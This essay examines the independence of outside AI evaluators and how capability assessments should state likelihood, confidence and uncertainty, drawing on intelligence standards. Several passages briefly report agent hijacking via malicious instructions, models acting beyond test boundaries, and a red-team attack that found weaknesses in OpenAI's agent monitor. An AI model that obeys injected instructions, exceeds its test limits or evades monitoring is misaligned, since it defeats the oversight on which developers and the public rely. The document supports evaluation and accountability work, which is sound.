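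| Epoch AI | Mostly released models | Benchmarks and trends | Grants and commissions, some from developers | Own results, unless a contract forbids it | Needs funders and clients |
| Faculty | Deep, but details unsettled | AI consultants | Paid by Anthropic | Unsettled | Parent company does other business with Anthropic |
| Intelligence agencies | Secret information on foreign programmes | Analysts of foreign states | Taxes | Mostly secret, with some public summaries | Serve the government of the day |

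A developer decides who sees its unreleased models, training data and internal records, so the outsiders with the deepest access usually depend on the company they are judging. Outsiders can test an open-weight model, or one sold to the public, without special permission. But they learn little that way about models a company uses only internally, and they get a closed model too late to advise on whether to release it.

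Whom to trust therefore depends partly on the question. A government institute or Epoch AI can study an open-weight model thoroughly without its developer's help. But an assessor needs access inside the company to find out whether its internal safeguards work, and the assessment is most trustworthy if the assessor chose what to examine and can tell readers what the company withheld.

### Access on the developer's terms

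METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. It then seems to have had no special access for some time, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 blog post. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its early work as informal pilots, without the formal arrangements it wanted.

Government institutes obtained firmer terms. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The agreements are voluntary. Testing of this kind has found problems that developers missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product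 that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time.

UK AISI received versions of OpenAI's models with some safeguards removed and could read their intermediate reasoning steps. It submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

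Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside bodies that tested one developer's model before release, and none had continuous access for more than three weeks. Long tasks and repeated runs use up that time quickly, and the testers also have to get their harness working.

Developers do have security reasons for caution. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had reported incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so mistakes in the tester's set-up can be dangerous. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole METR's key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. *How we protect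 confidential information* (METR, 2026) explains that METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to limit leaks.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how dependence can affect an assessor. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. If the researchers had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report without the more complete set.

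OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that the published report omitted nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. Everyone involved knew that OpenAI would decide whom to invite next, so it did not have to threaten them to have this influence.

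METR has still published conclusions that a developer would not have welcomed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR thought the conclusion was probably right. METR published both the original and the updated review, with an appendix on how it carried out the review and how the two versions differed. Readers can therefore see what changed when METR took account of Anthropic's planned revisions.

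### Money and staff

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore depends less on developers' goodwill for its income than a firm that charges them fees, but without that goodwill it would have much less to assess.

METR has a staffing problem that money has not solved. Beth Barnes, who founded it in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, has complained that it cannot hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. AI developers compete for the same people. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* puts the median pay of US professors of philosophy, political science and economics at $80,000 to $124,000, and says an entry-level research economist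 at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Many experts also join developers because they can learn more about AI from inside, but they then have a stake in a company they might otherwise have criticised.

The shortage affects the quality of the work. Only three researchers examined the Hugging Face incident on site, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. To keep trade secrets from leaking, companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This could make the shortage worse, because each laboratory would have fewer experts to draw on.

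Paid assessors can hire staff more easily, but they have a reason to please the client. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents third-party assessment as a way to check safety claims and guard against blind spots. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised the policy, OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing, and the payment never depends on whether the results are good or bad. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but assessors who hope to be hired again still have a reason to please the client.

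Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's evaluations and has also run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from evaluators argues that nobody who assesses a laboratory from inside should have other significant business with it. Accenture does not meet that standard, however competent Faculty's staff may be.

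### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A non-profit can also have an undisclosed conflict of interest. When Epoch AI published its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2 per cent of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It had not told all the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said in January 2025 that a contract had forbidden earlier disclosure, and admitted that Epoch should have pressed harder for the right to be open.

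As Open Philanthropy noted, OpenAI had access to the FrontierMath benchmark, ran the test itself and used much more computing power than earlier tests had. FrontierMath was therefore a held-out test for other developers but not for OpenAI, and readers of the first announcements could not have known this. That weakened any comparison between o3 and a rival's model.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch reported a verbal agreement that it would not, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept it. A company can also benefit without breaking such an agreement, for example by testing several versions of a model on the problems and announcing the best score. But OpenAI's access did not make the problems easier or help other developers' models.

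Epoch made the arrangement public, described who could see which problems, and prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these 50, and both sets were equally hard, contamination would be a likely explanation. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test, and the model scored about 10 per cent. This does not prove that the earlier score was false, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch used a different set-up and a newer version of the benchmark.

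### The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

Governments have interests too. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from US companies on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, opened with a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Some of the announcement's broader claims go well beyond the results.

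| What CAISI measured | What the announcement claims |
|---|---|
| The best US model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, the largest gap in the results | American AI "dominates" and DeepSeek is "far behind" (Lutnick) |
| One US model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best, at similar performance | DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable US models |
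| Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to obey malicious instructions | Relying on foreign AI is dangerous (Lutnick) |

The hijacking result is a good reason not to give a DeepSeek agent access to company email without further protection. It does not apply to French or Canadian models, because CAISI tested none. The announcement also omits the two rates behind the ratio. An increase from 1 to 12 per cent and an increase from 5 to 60 per cent are both twelvefold, but a buyer might accept the first and not the second. CAISI, not the minister, made the claim about cost, and based it on one favourable comparison.

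Critics can also object to the choice of questions. A White House plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI measured how often models repeated inaccurate narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. Its published findings include no equivalent measure for narratives that the US government favours. The Decoder later suspected a political agenda behind CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

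Lutnick's statement does not change CAISI's scores. CAISI named the models it compared, and since DeepSeek's are open-weight, anyone can repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. UK AISI and Epoch AI have since also found that leading Chinese models are months behind the frontier. In 2026, CAISI reported favourably on the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit the earlier message. The 2025 measurements are therefore reasonable evidence about the three DeepSeek models, while Lutnick's conclusion is a policy argument that needs other support. US intelligence agencies try to keep evidence and policy argument separate, and ODNI states that they do not make policy recommendations.

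The government's stake has since grown. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and officials approved its early customers one by one, according to Hashim. A government institute that tests a model may now be giving evidence to officials who decide whether the model is released and who also want American companies to stay ahead.

Political influence can also affect what an assessment leaves out, which is harder for readers to notice. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment gave AI more attention than before, but it barely mentioned election interference or disinformation, which had been prominent in 2024. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) links the omission to the administration's dismantling of efforts against misinformation. The agencies may instead have had other priorities,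 and readers can't tell from the public document. The assessment also treats AI mainly as a force in war and in competition with China, so it can't replace tests of particular models.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

The standard example of an institution's judgement failing is the US intelligence community's October 2002 estimate, which concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The estimate's claim that Iraq had mobile biological-weapons laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, whom the CIA had not been able to question itself. The CIA also thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for rockets.

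The analysts expected Iraq to be hiding weapons, so they treated the lack of evidence as a sign of concealment, much as the Team B panel had done when assessing the Soviet Union's ability to detect submarines. The estimate recorded dissents, but its main judgements were far more confident than the evidence justified.

People still dispute whether political pressure contributed. A Senate committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 found no evidence that officials had made analysts change their judgements. Several Democrats on the committee thought it had defined pressure too narrowly. Paul Pillar, who had been the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, argued in 2006 that policymakers had influenced the work through the questions they kept asking and the answers they plainly wanted. Both accounts could be true, since analysts who know what their readers want may adjust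 their judgements without being told to. Even the commission accepted that the atmosphere had not encouraged scepticism.

### Joint tests, fixed tests and an ombudsman

If two governments assess a model together, neither can control the wording alone. US and UK institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3. They published on 23 July, a week after the model's release but four days before its developer planned to let anyone download it, so defenders could still use the result.

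The assessment contains no ministerial statement. It acknowledges that the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and that their simulated company network had no active defenders. It also discloses that the institutes switched off the safeguards that closed US models have in their public versions. This makes the comparison of ability fairer, because Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

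A joint test is still one measurement, because both governments rely on the same tasks and share any possible errors. The United States and the United Kingdom are also allies with a similar interest in Chinese AI. If a government without that interest repeated the tests and got similar results, the finding would be more persuasive.

A single institute can also guard against its own bias. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it did this by committing to its tests in advance and reproducing one of the developer's published scores.

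Intelligence analysts have a further protection in the analytic ombudsman, whom ODNI appointed in response to the 2004 reform law. The ombudsman gives analysts confidential advice, arbitrates disputes and can start an inquiry into political interference or biased reporting. The ombudsman also surveys analysts about objectivity, and ODNI separately reviews hundreds of finished reports. But the ombudsman advises the director of national intelligence, so this protection is weakest when the pressure comes from the top.

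AI assessment could use something similar, an ombudsman outside the chain of command. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also claims that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators will learn less from frightened staff, and an ombudsman would give those staff someone to take their concerns to.

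### The right to publish

Giving outside evaluators access benefits the public only if they can report what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But Reuters' sources claimed that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. A contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

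Such a clause is normal in the technology industry, but a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, how a company trained a model may explain why the model cheats. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the evaluators' open letter, which calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

By 15 October Anthropic had settled on three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some of the information. The third tier adds employee-level access,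 which only METR has.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow, pre-agreed categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Readers then at least know that something is missing and whether METR agrees with leaving it out. Readers can still lose a lot, as they did with the redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic's pace.

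### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both pledged in September to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to carry this out. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. METR has since published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report.

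Anthropic compares the arrangement with the supervision of large banks, where regulators station examiners permanently. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks do not choose their examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
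|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
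| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

These are useful subjects, and the assessors are credible. But thezvi argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed employees regard the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of an assessor's team.

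Apollo's rules on interviews are an example of such limits. If an employee told Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but when a damaging statement is true and Apollo can't establish it independently, the public might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

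Short projects can still produce results. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. Permanent access matters more for questions that nobody anticipated when drawing up the contract.

### Promises and legal duties

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could satisfy it with a brief review by a firm of its choice. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing the November agreements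 (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

Illinois law goes further than the accord by placing audit duties on AI developers, so a developer cannot refuse an audit. But an auditor is not independent if the developer chooses and pays the firm, and even an independent auditor is limited by the quality of the available tests. Evaluators and AI companies told NPR that these tests are far from good enough to ensure that systems always behave as people intend.

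Courts offer another way to obtain evidence, because they can order a company to hand over documents, which an evaluator working under contract cannot do. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But the state's lawyers will select the evidence that helps them win.

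## How should a capability assessment be written?

Even readers who trust an assessor need the report to explain what the assessor believes and why. A good report presents this in the order readers need it, starting with the bottom line, then the key judgements, how likely each is to be true, how strong the evidence is, the sources and their limits, the assumptions, other interpretations of the evidence, any dissent, and the findings that would change the conclusion.

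The bottom line answers the reader's question in one sentence. ICD 203, the US directive on analytic standards, requires analysts to draw it from all their judgements together, so they should not just lead with the most striking one. An assessor advising a regulator on a release might write, "The model can probably take over a small company's network without human help if nobody is defending it." A regulator who reads only this sentence learns the ability in question, how likely the model is to have it and the main condition.

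The key judgements break the bottom line into claims specific enough to check, such as "With 50 million tokens and standard hacking tools, the model would complete a 32-step network attack in at least a quarter of its attempts." A claim like "The model has advanced cyber skills" is too vague. Separate judgements also let the assessor give each claim its own level of confidence.

### Likelihood

ODNI gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and ties both to the same ranges.

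| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who mix terms from the two sets must tell readers that the paired terms mean the same thing. The scale has no term for 0 or 100 per cent, since a judgement is never certain.

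Sherman Kent proposed a similar table in 1964. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) reports that he surveyed 23 intelligence officers and found that they attached different numbers to the same expressions. His table had gaps. For example, "almost certainly not" ended at 12 per cent and "probably not" began at 20, so an analyst who thought an event had a 15 per cent chance had no expression for it.

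Since then, a synthesis of 20 studies, cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), has found that different populations broadly agree on what most of 52 expressions mean, with "possible" as the main exception. But *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) reports large differences between individuals, especially over phrases for probabilities between 20 and 80 per cent. Both findings can be true because two groups can have the same average interpretation even if the people in each group disagree. An assessor writes for individuals, and "likely" and "unlikely" fall in the range where individuals differ most.

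Official definitions differ too. NATO defines "likely" as 60 to 90 per cent, so an 85 per cent chance is "likely" in a NATO report and "very likely" under ICD 203. "Could" and "might" are even more ambiguous. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski asked readers whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys the higher probability, and they split almost evenly.

A table defining probability words at the front of a report does little to help readers. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They then measured how much each answer overlapped with the official ICD 203 range. For example, if someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent and the official range is 5 to 20, the two ranges share 10 points of a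 combined span of 19, an overlap of 53 per cent.

Readers who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32 per cent. The average was 66 per cent when the range followed the word in brackets. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the word, made little difference, possibly because few readers look such things up. In an earlier study of climate reports, people opened the linked table only about one time in eight.

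The 66 per cent figure should be read with some caution, because readers in that group could copy the range in front of them. The measure also penalises people who give a narrow answer inside the official range. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, rescored the data without this penalty. Agreement rose for every format, but it was still higher with numbers.

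Mandel and Irwin then ran their own experiment with 1,202 people, using NATO's scale and showing everyone a table of its terms at the start. Readers understood the forecast more accurately when it contained numbers, and adding words to the numbers made no difference. An assessment can still include both, because "likely (about 70 per cent)" reads more naturally than a bare figure.

Numbers also help keep advice out of a factual judgement. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words convey implicit recommendations more clearly than probabilities, and that numbers do the reverse. They did not find that numbers always make a forecaster more credible.

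### Do percentages feign precision?

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, tried stating likelihoods as percentages in January 1976. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the trial to senior officials who disliked phrases such as "hostilities possibly will" and wondered why analysts could not give odds as weather forecasters do. Beside selected judgements, analysts printed a percentage and a letter (A, B or C) showing their confidence in the source material.

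The agency then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. A majority liked the percentages, which they said increased their confidence in the agency's judgements, but few liked the letters. The 17 per cent who replied may have been the keenest readers, however. From July the agency gave percentages for all major judgements in one of its main products and dropped the letters.

The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio thinks it ended largely because the officials who had pushed for it left. A 1977 study, based on interviews with 97 readers and producers of intelligence, found little demand for numbers, although it acknowledged that "probably" meant different things to different people. Some analysts in the trial also warned that a percentage could make a hunch about the future seem more precise than it was.

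This objection is still common. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst argues that even seven steps require overly fine distinctions, and proposes four. The analyst recalls that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the official scale. But the scale is less demanding than this criticism implies, since "likely" covers 25 percentage points and only the two end steps are less than 5 points wide.

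The Brier score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts, shows how much rounding costs. If a well-calibrated forecaster believes q but reports r, her expected score is worse by

(q − r)²

If her beliefs are spread evenly between 55 and 80 per cent and she reports them all as 67.5, the middle of "likely", she loses 0.0052 in accuracy on average. If she rounds to the nearest 10 per cent instead, she loses only about 0.0008. The loss from using a scale of words is roughly six times the loss from rounding, though both are small.

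Forecasting tournaments suggest that forecasters' numerical probabilities contain useful precision that is lost when they are converted to words. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common probability words, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, consistently made them less accurate. The study did not cover judgements about AI systems, for which an assessor may have less precise knowledge.

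The Brier score also understates the harm from rounding when an event is rare but serious. "Almost no chance" covers both 1 and 5 per cent. Reporting one instead of the other changes the expected score by only 0.0016, but it changes the risk estimate by a factor of five for a regulator planning for a catastrophe. An assessor could reasonably round to the nearest 5 or 10 per cent in the middle of the scale and give finer figures near the ends, if the evidence supports them. "About 70 per cent" is much more informative than "probably", and still makes clear that the figure is approximate.

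### Confidence and its reasons

Readers cannot tell from a likelihood alone how easily new evidence could change it. Suppose one model has solved 7 of 10 tasks and another 700 of 1,000, and an assessor gives each a 70 per cent chance of solving the next task. If each model then fails three times, the first's success rate falls to 54 per cent, while the second's barely changes. The assessor should have low confidence in the first estimate and high confidence in the second.

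ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the model is likely to succeed" leaves readers unsure how likely success is. The analyst should instead write, "The model is likely to succeed. We have high confidence in this judgement because two independent teams got the same result."

The US National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's joint estimates, has explained its three confidence levels in a standard text box. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible but not good enough, or not corroborated enough, for a higher level. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that analysts have serious concerns about the source.

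Agencies have not applied confidence levels consistently. A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, released by ODNI (2024), found that agencies disagreed about the criteria. All stressed the quality of sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The 2015 rule about separate sentences did not end the confusion.

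The paper also points out that likelihood and confidence are not independent. In its example, an analyst judges with low confidence that a fictional country, Sylvania, will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour tomorrow. The paper calls this combination nonsensical, presumably because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. An analyst with so little evidence should have given a less extreme probability.

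The paper offers four options for confidence levels: better guidance, a more rigorous version, a replacement, or no change. Until these are tested, people assessing AI systems can avoid much of the problem by always giving the reason for a level. Since "moderate confidence" alone could mean almost anything, they could write "moderate confidence, because we had the model for three days and could not read its reasoning", so that readers know what was missing.

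### Sources, assumptions and disagreement

An assessment should state a source's main weakness beside the judgement that depends on that source. In 1975 Anthony Cordesman, a Pentagon official, complained that intelligence reports buried their limits in footnotes and annexes. ICD 203 encourages a short summary that identifies the most important sources and their strengths and weaknesses.

An assessor need not list every assumption, but should state any that the argument depends on or that fills a gap in the evidence, and explain how the judgement would change if it were wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly doubts add up, using a small part of an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause cyber harm. The argument has seven components, all of which must hold. Being 95 per cent confident in the conclusion requires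 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With only 95 per cent confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the components are independent, and a conclusion reached by several separate routes would be more probable. But it shows why an assessor who finds each step of an argument convincing can still be wrong to call the conclusion "almost certain".

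An assessment should state how likely each competing explanation of a result is. If there is a 25 per cent chance that a model failed because of a poor harness, a regulator may want to pay for a better harness before deciding. The assessment should put any dissent next to the judgement it disputes, with the dissenter's reasons. If it only mentions many pages later that "views differed", readers cannot tell whether the dissenters had better evidence.

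Finally, the assessor should name findings that would change the judgement and say roughly how much each would change it. Instead of "We will monitor developments", which commits no one to anything, the assessor could write "If the model completes the attack in 3 of 10 runs with a larger budget, we will raise the likelihood from 20 to at least 60 per cent". This commits the assessor to a specific revision, and other testers can see which experiment to run.

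### CAISI's report on GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 follows many of these rules. Its first finding is that GLM-5.2 was "probably" ahead of every other open-weight model at its release. It then compares the model with GPT-5.2 overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity, and gives the details of the tests later.

For each subject, a table shows CAISI's overall assessment, its own results and the developer's claims. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private programming benchmark. The table also shows where Z.ai had published no results, as on cybersecurity.

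CAISI also discloses its settings. It ran a compressed version of the model on its own servers, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. It allowed 1 million tokens per task on two benchmarks and 500,000 on another, counting input tokens at a reduced rate. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 to check that neither the compression nor a setup mistake had worsened the model's performance.

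The word "probably" suits the evidence. The results table has scores for both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight benchmarks. GLM-5.2 is ahead on six and behind on two. On seven of the eight, the difference is less than 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The largest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 per cent and DeepSeek 32 per cent. But DeepSeek's score there is an estimate based on only some of the problems. CAISI mentions this in a note under the table, though a limit this important to the comparison belongs in the text.

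The error bars could mislead readers because they show 95 per cent intervals on the charts of overall ability but standard errors on the charts of individual benchmarks. The results table gives figures such as 41.7 ± 4.5 for PortBench without explaining the ±. Readers can work out that these are standard errors from the number of questions in several other benchmarks. The 95 per cent interval for PortBench would then run from about 33 to 51 per cent, nearly twice as wide as the printed range.

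CAISI also does not define "probably", give a level of confidence, record any dissent or name findings that would change its verdict. It calls PortBench "uncontaminated" without explaining how it knows. It used 15 benchmarks for its overall scale, down from 16 in May, and does not say why. The cover is dated 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so either the date is wrong or someone revised the report without noting it.

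ICD 203 does not bind CAISI, which is not an intelligence agency, but CAISI would need to add only a few sentences to meet most of the standard. With invented likelihoods, they might read: "GLM-5.2 was probably (about 70 per cent) the most capable open-weight model when it was released. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because most of GLM-5.2's leads over DeepSeek V4 Pro are small and we ran only part of one cyber test on DeepSeek. If DeepSeek matched GLM-5.2 on the full test, we would lower the likelihood to about 50 per cent."

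### The STREAM standard

STREAM, a checklist for the reports developers publish with their models, adds rules about prompts and token limits, which ICD 203 lacks because it was not written for AI tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria and covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. Its criteria measure how well a developer reports a test, so a thorough report of a bad test could score highly.

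| Element | ICD 203 | STREAM | CAISI on GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the conclusion | Fixed terms and ranges | Not required | "Probably", undefined |
| Confidence | Reasons required; separate from likelihood | Not required | None |
| Uncertainty of scores | No specific rule | Interval or similar measure, and number of runs | Given, but of two kinds |
| Test set-up | Describe methods | Version, safeguards, prompts, tools and limits | Most of these |
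| Human comparison | No specific rule | Expert scores, or a reason for leaving them out | Other models only |
| Dissent | Required if significant | Required if notable | None |
| What would change the verdict | Indicators, where appropriate | Results that would have falsified it | None |

STREAM's most demanding rule is that developers should state which results would have reversed their conclusion and whether they registered this before testing. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that access to the model raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. After making such a promise, a developer could not easily move the threshold once it had seen the scores.

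Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria, including the falsification rule, full details of elicitation and a sample question. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the developers published their reports before STREAM existed and all three reviewers had helped to write it. But two of the reviewers judged most of the tests separately, and they let the companies respond.

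One of their examples shows how an omitted detail can change a conclusion. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both scored 59 per cent. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought o3 was no better at virology than o1, but the easier format may have hidden the improvement.

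### "Cannot rule out" and "has reached"

Developers set capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. A statement about whether a model has reached a threshold is a capability judgement, and its wording determines what readers can conclude from it.

| Wording | Evidence behind it | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "We rule out" the capability | The model failed at something the capability requires, despite good elicitation | Special precautions are unnecessary for now |
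| "We cannot rule out" the capability | The tests did not exclude it | Precautions may be wise, but it is still unknown whether the model has the capability |
| The model "has reached" the threshold | Tests or events demonstrate the capability | The model can do it, and plans should assume so |

"Cannot rule out" is especially easy to misread because intelligence analysts and AI developers may use it differently. According to the National Intelligence Council's text box, analysts use it for events that are unlikely or remote but serious enough to mention. A developer may mean only that its tests were inconclusive, in which case the probability that the system has the capability could be 10 per cent or 60 per cent. An official used to intelligence estimates could easily assume the lower figure.

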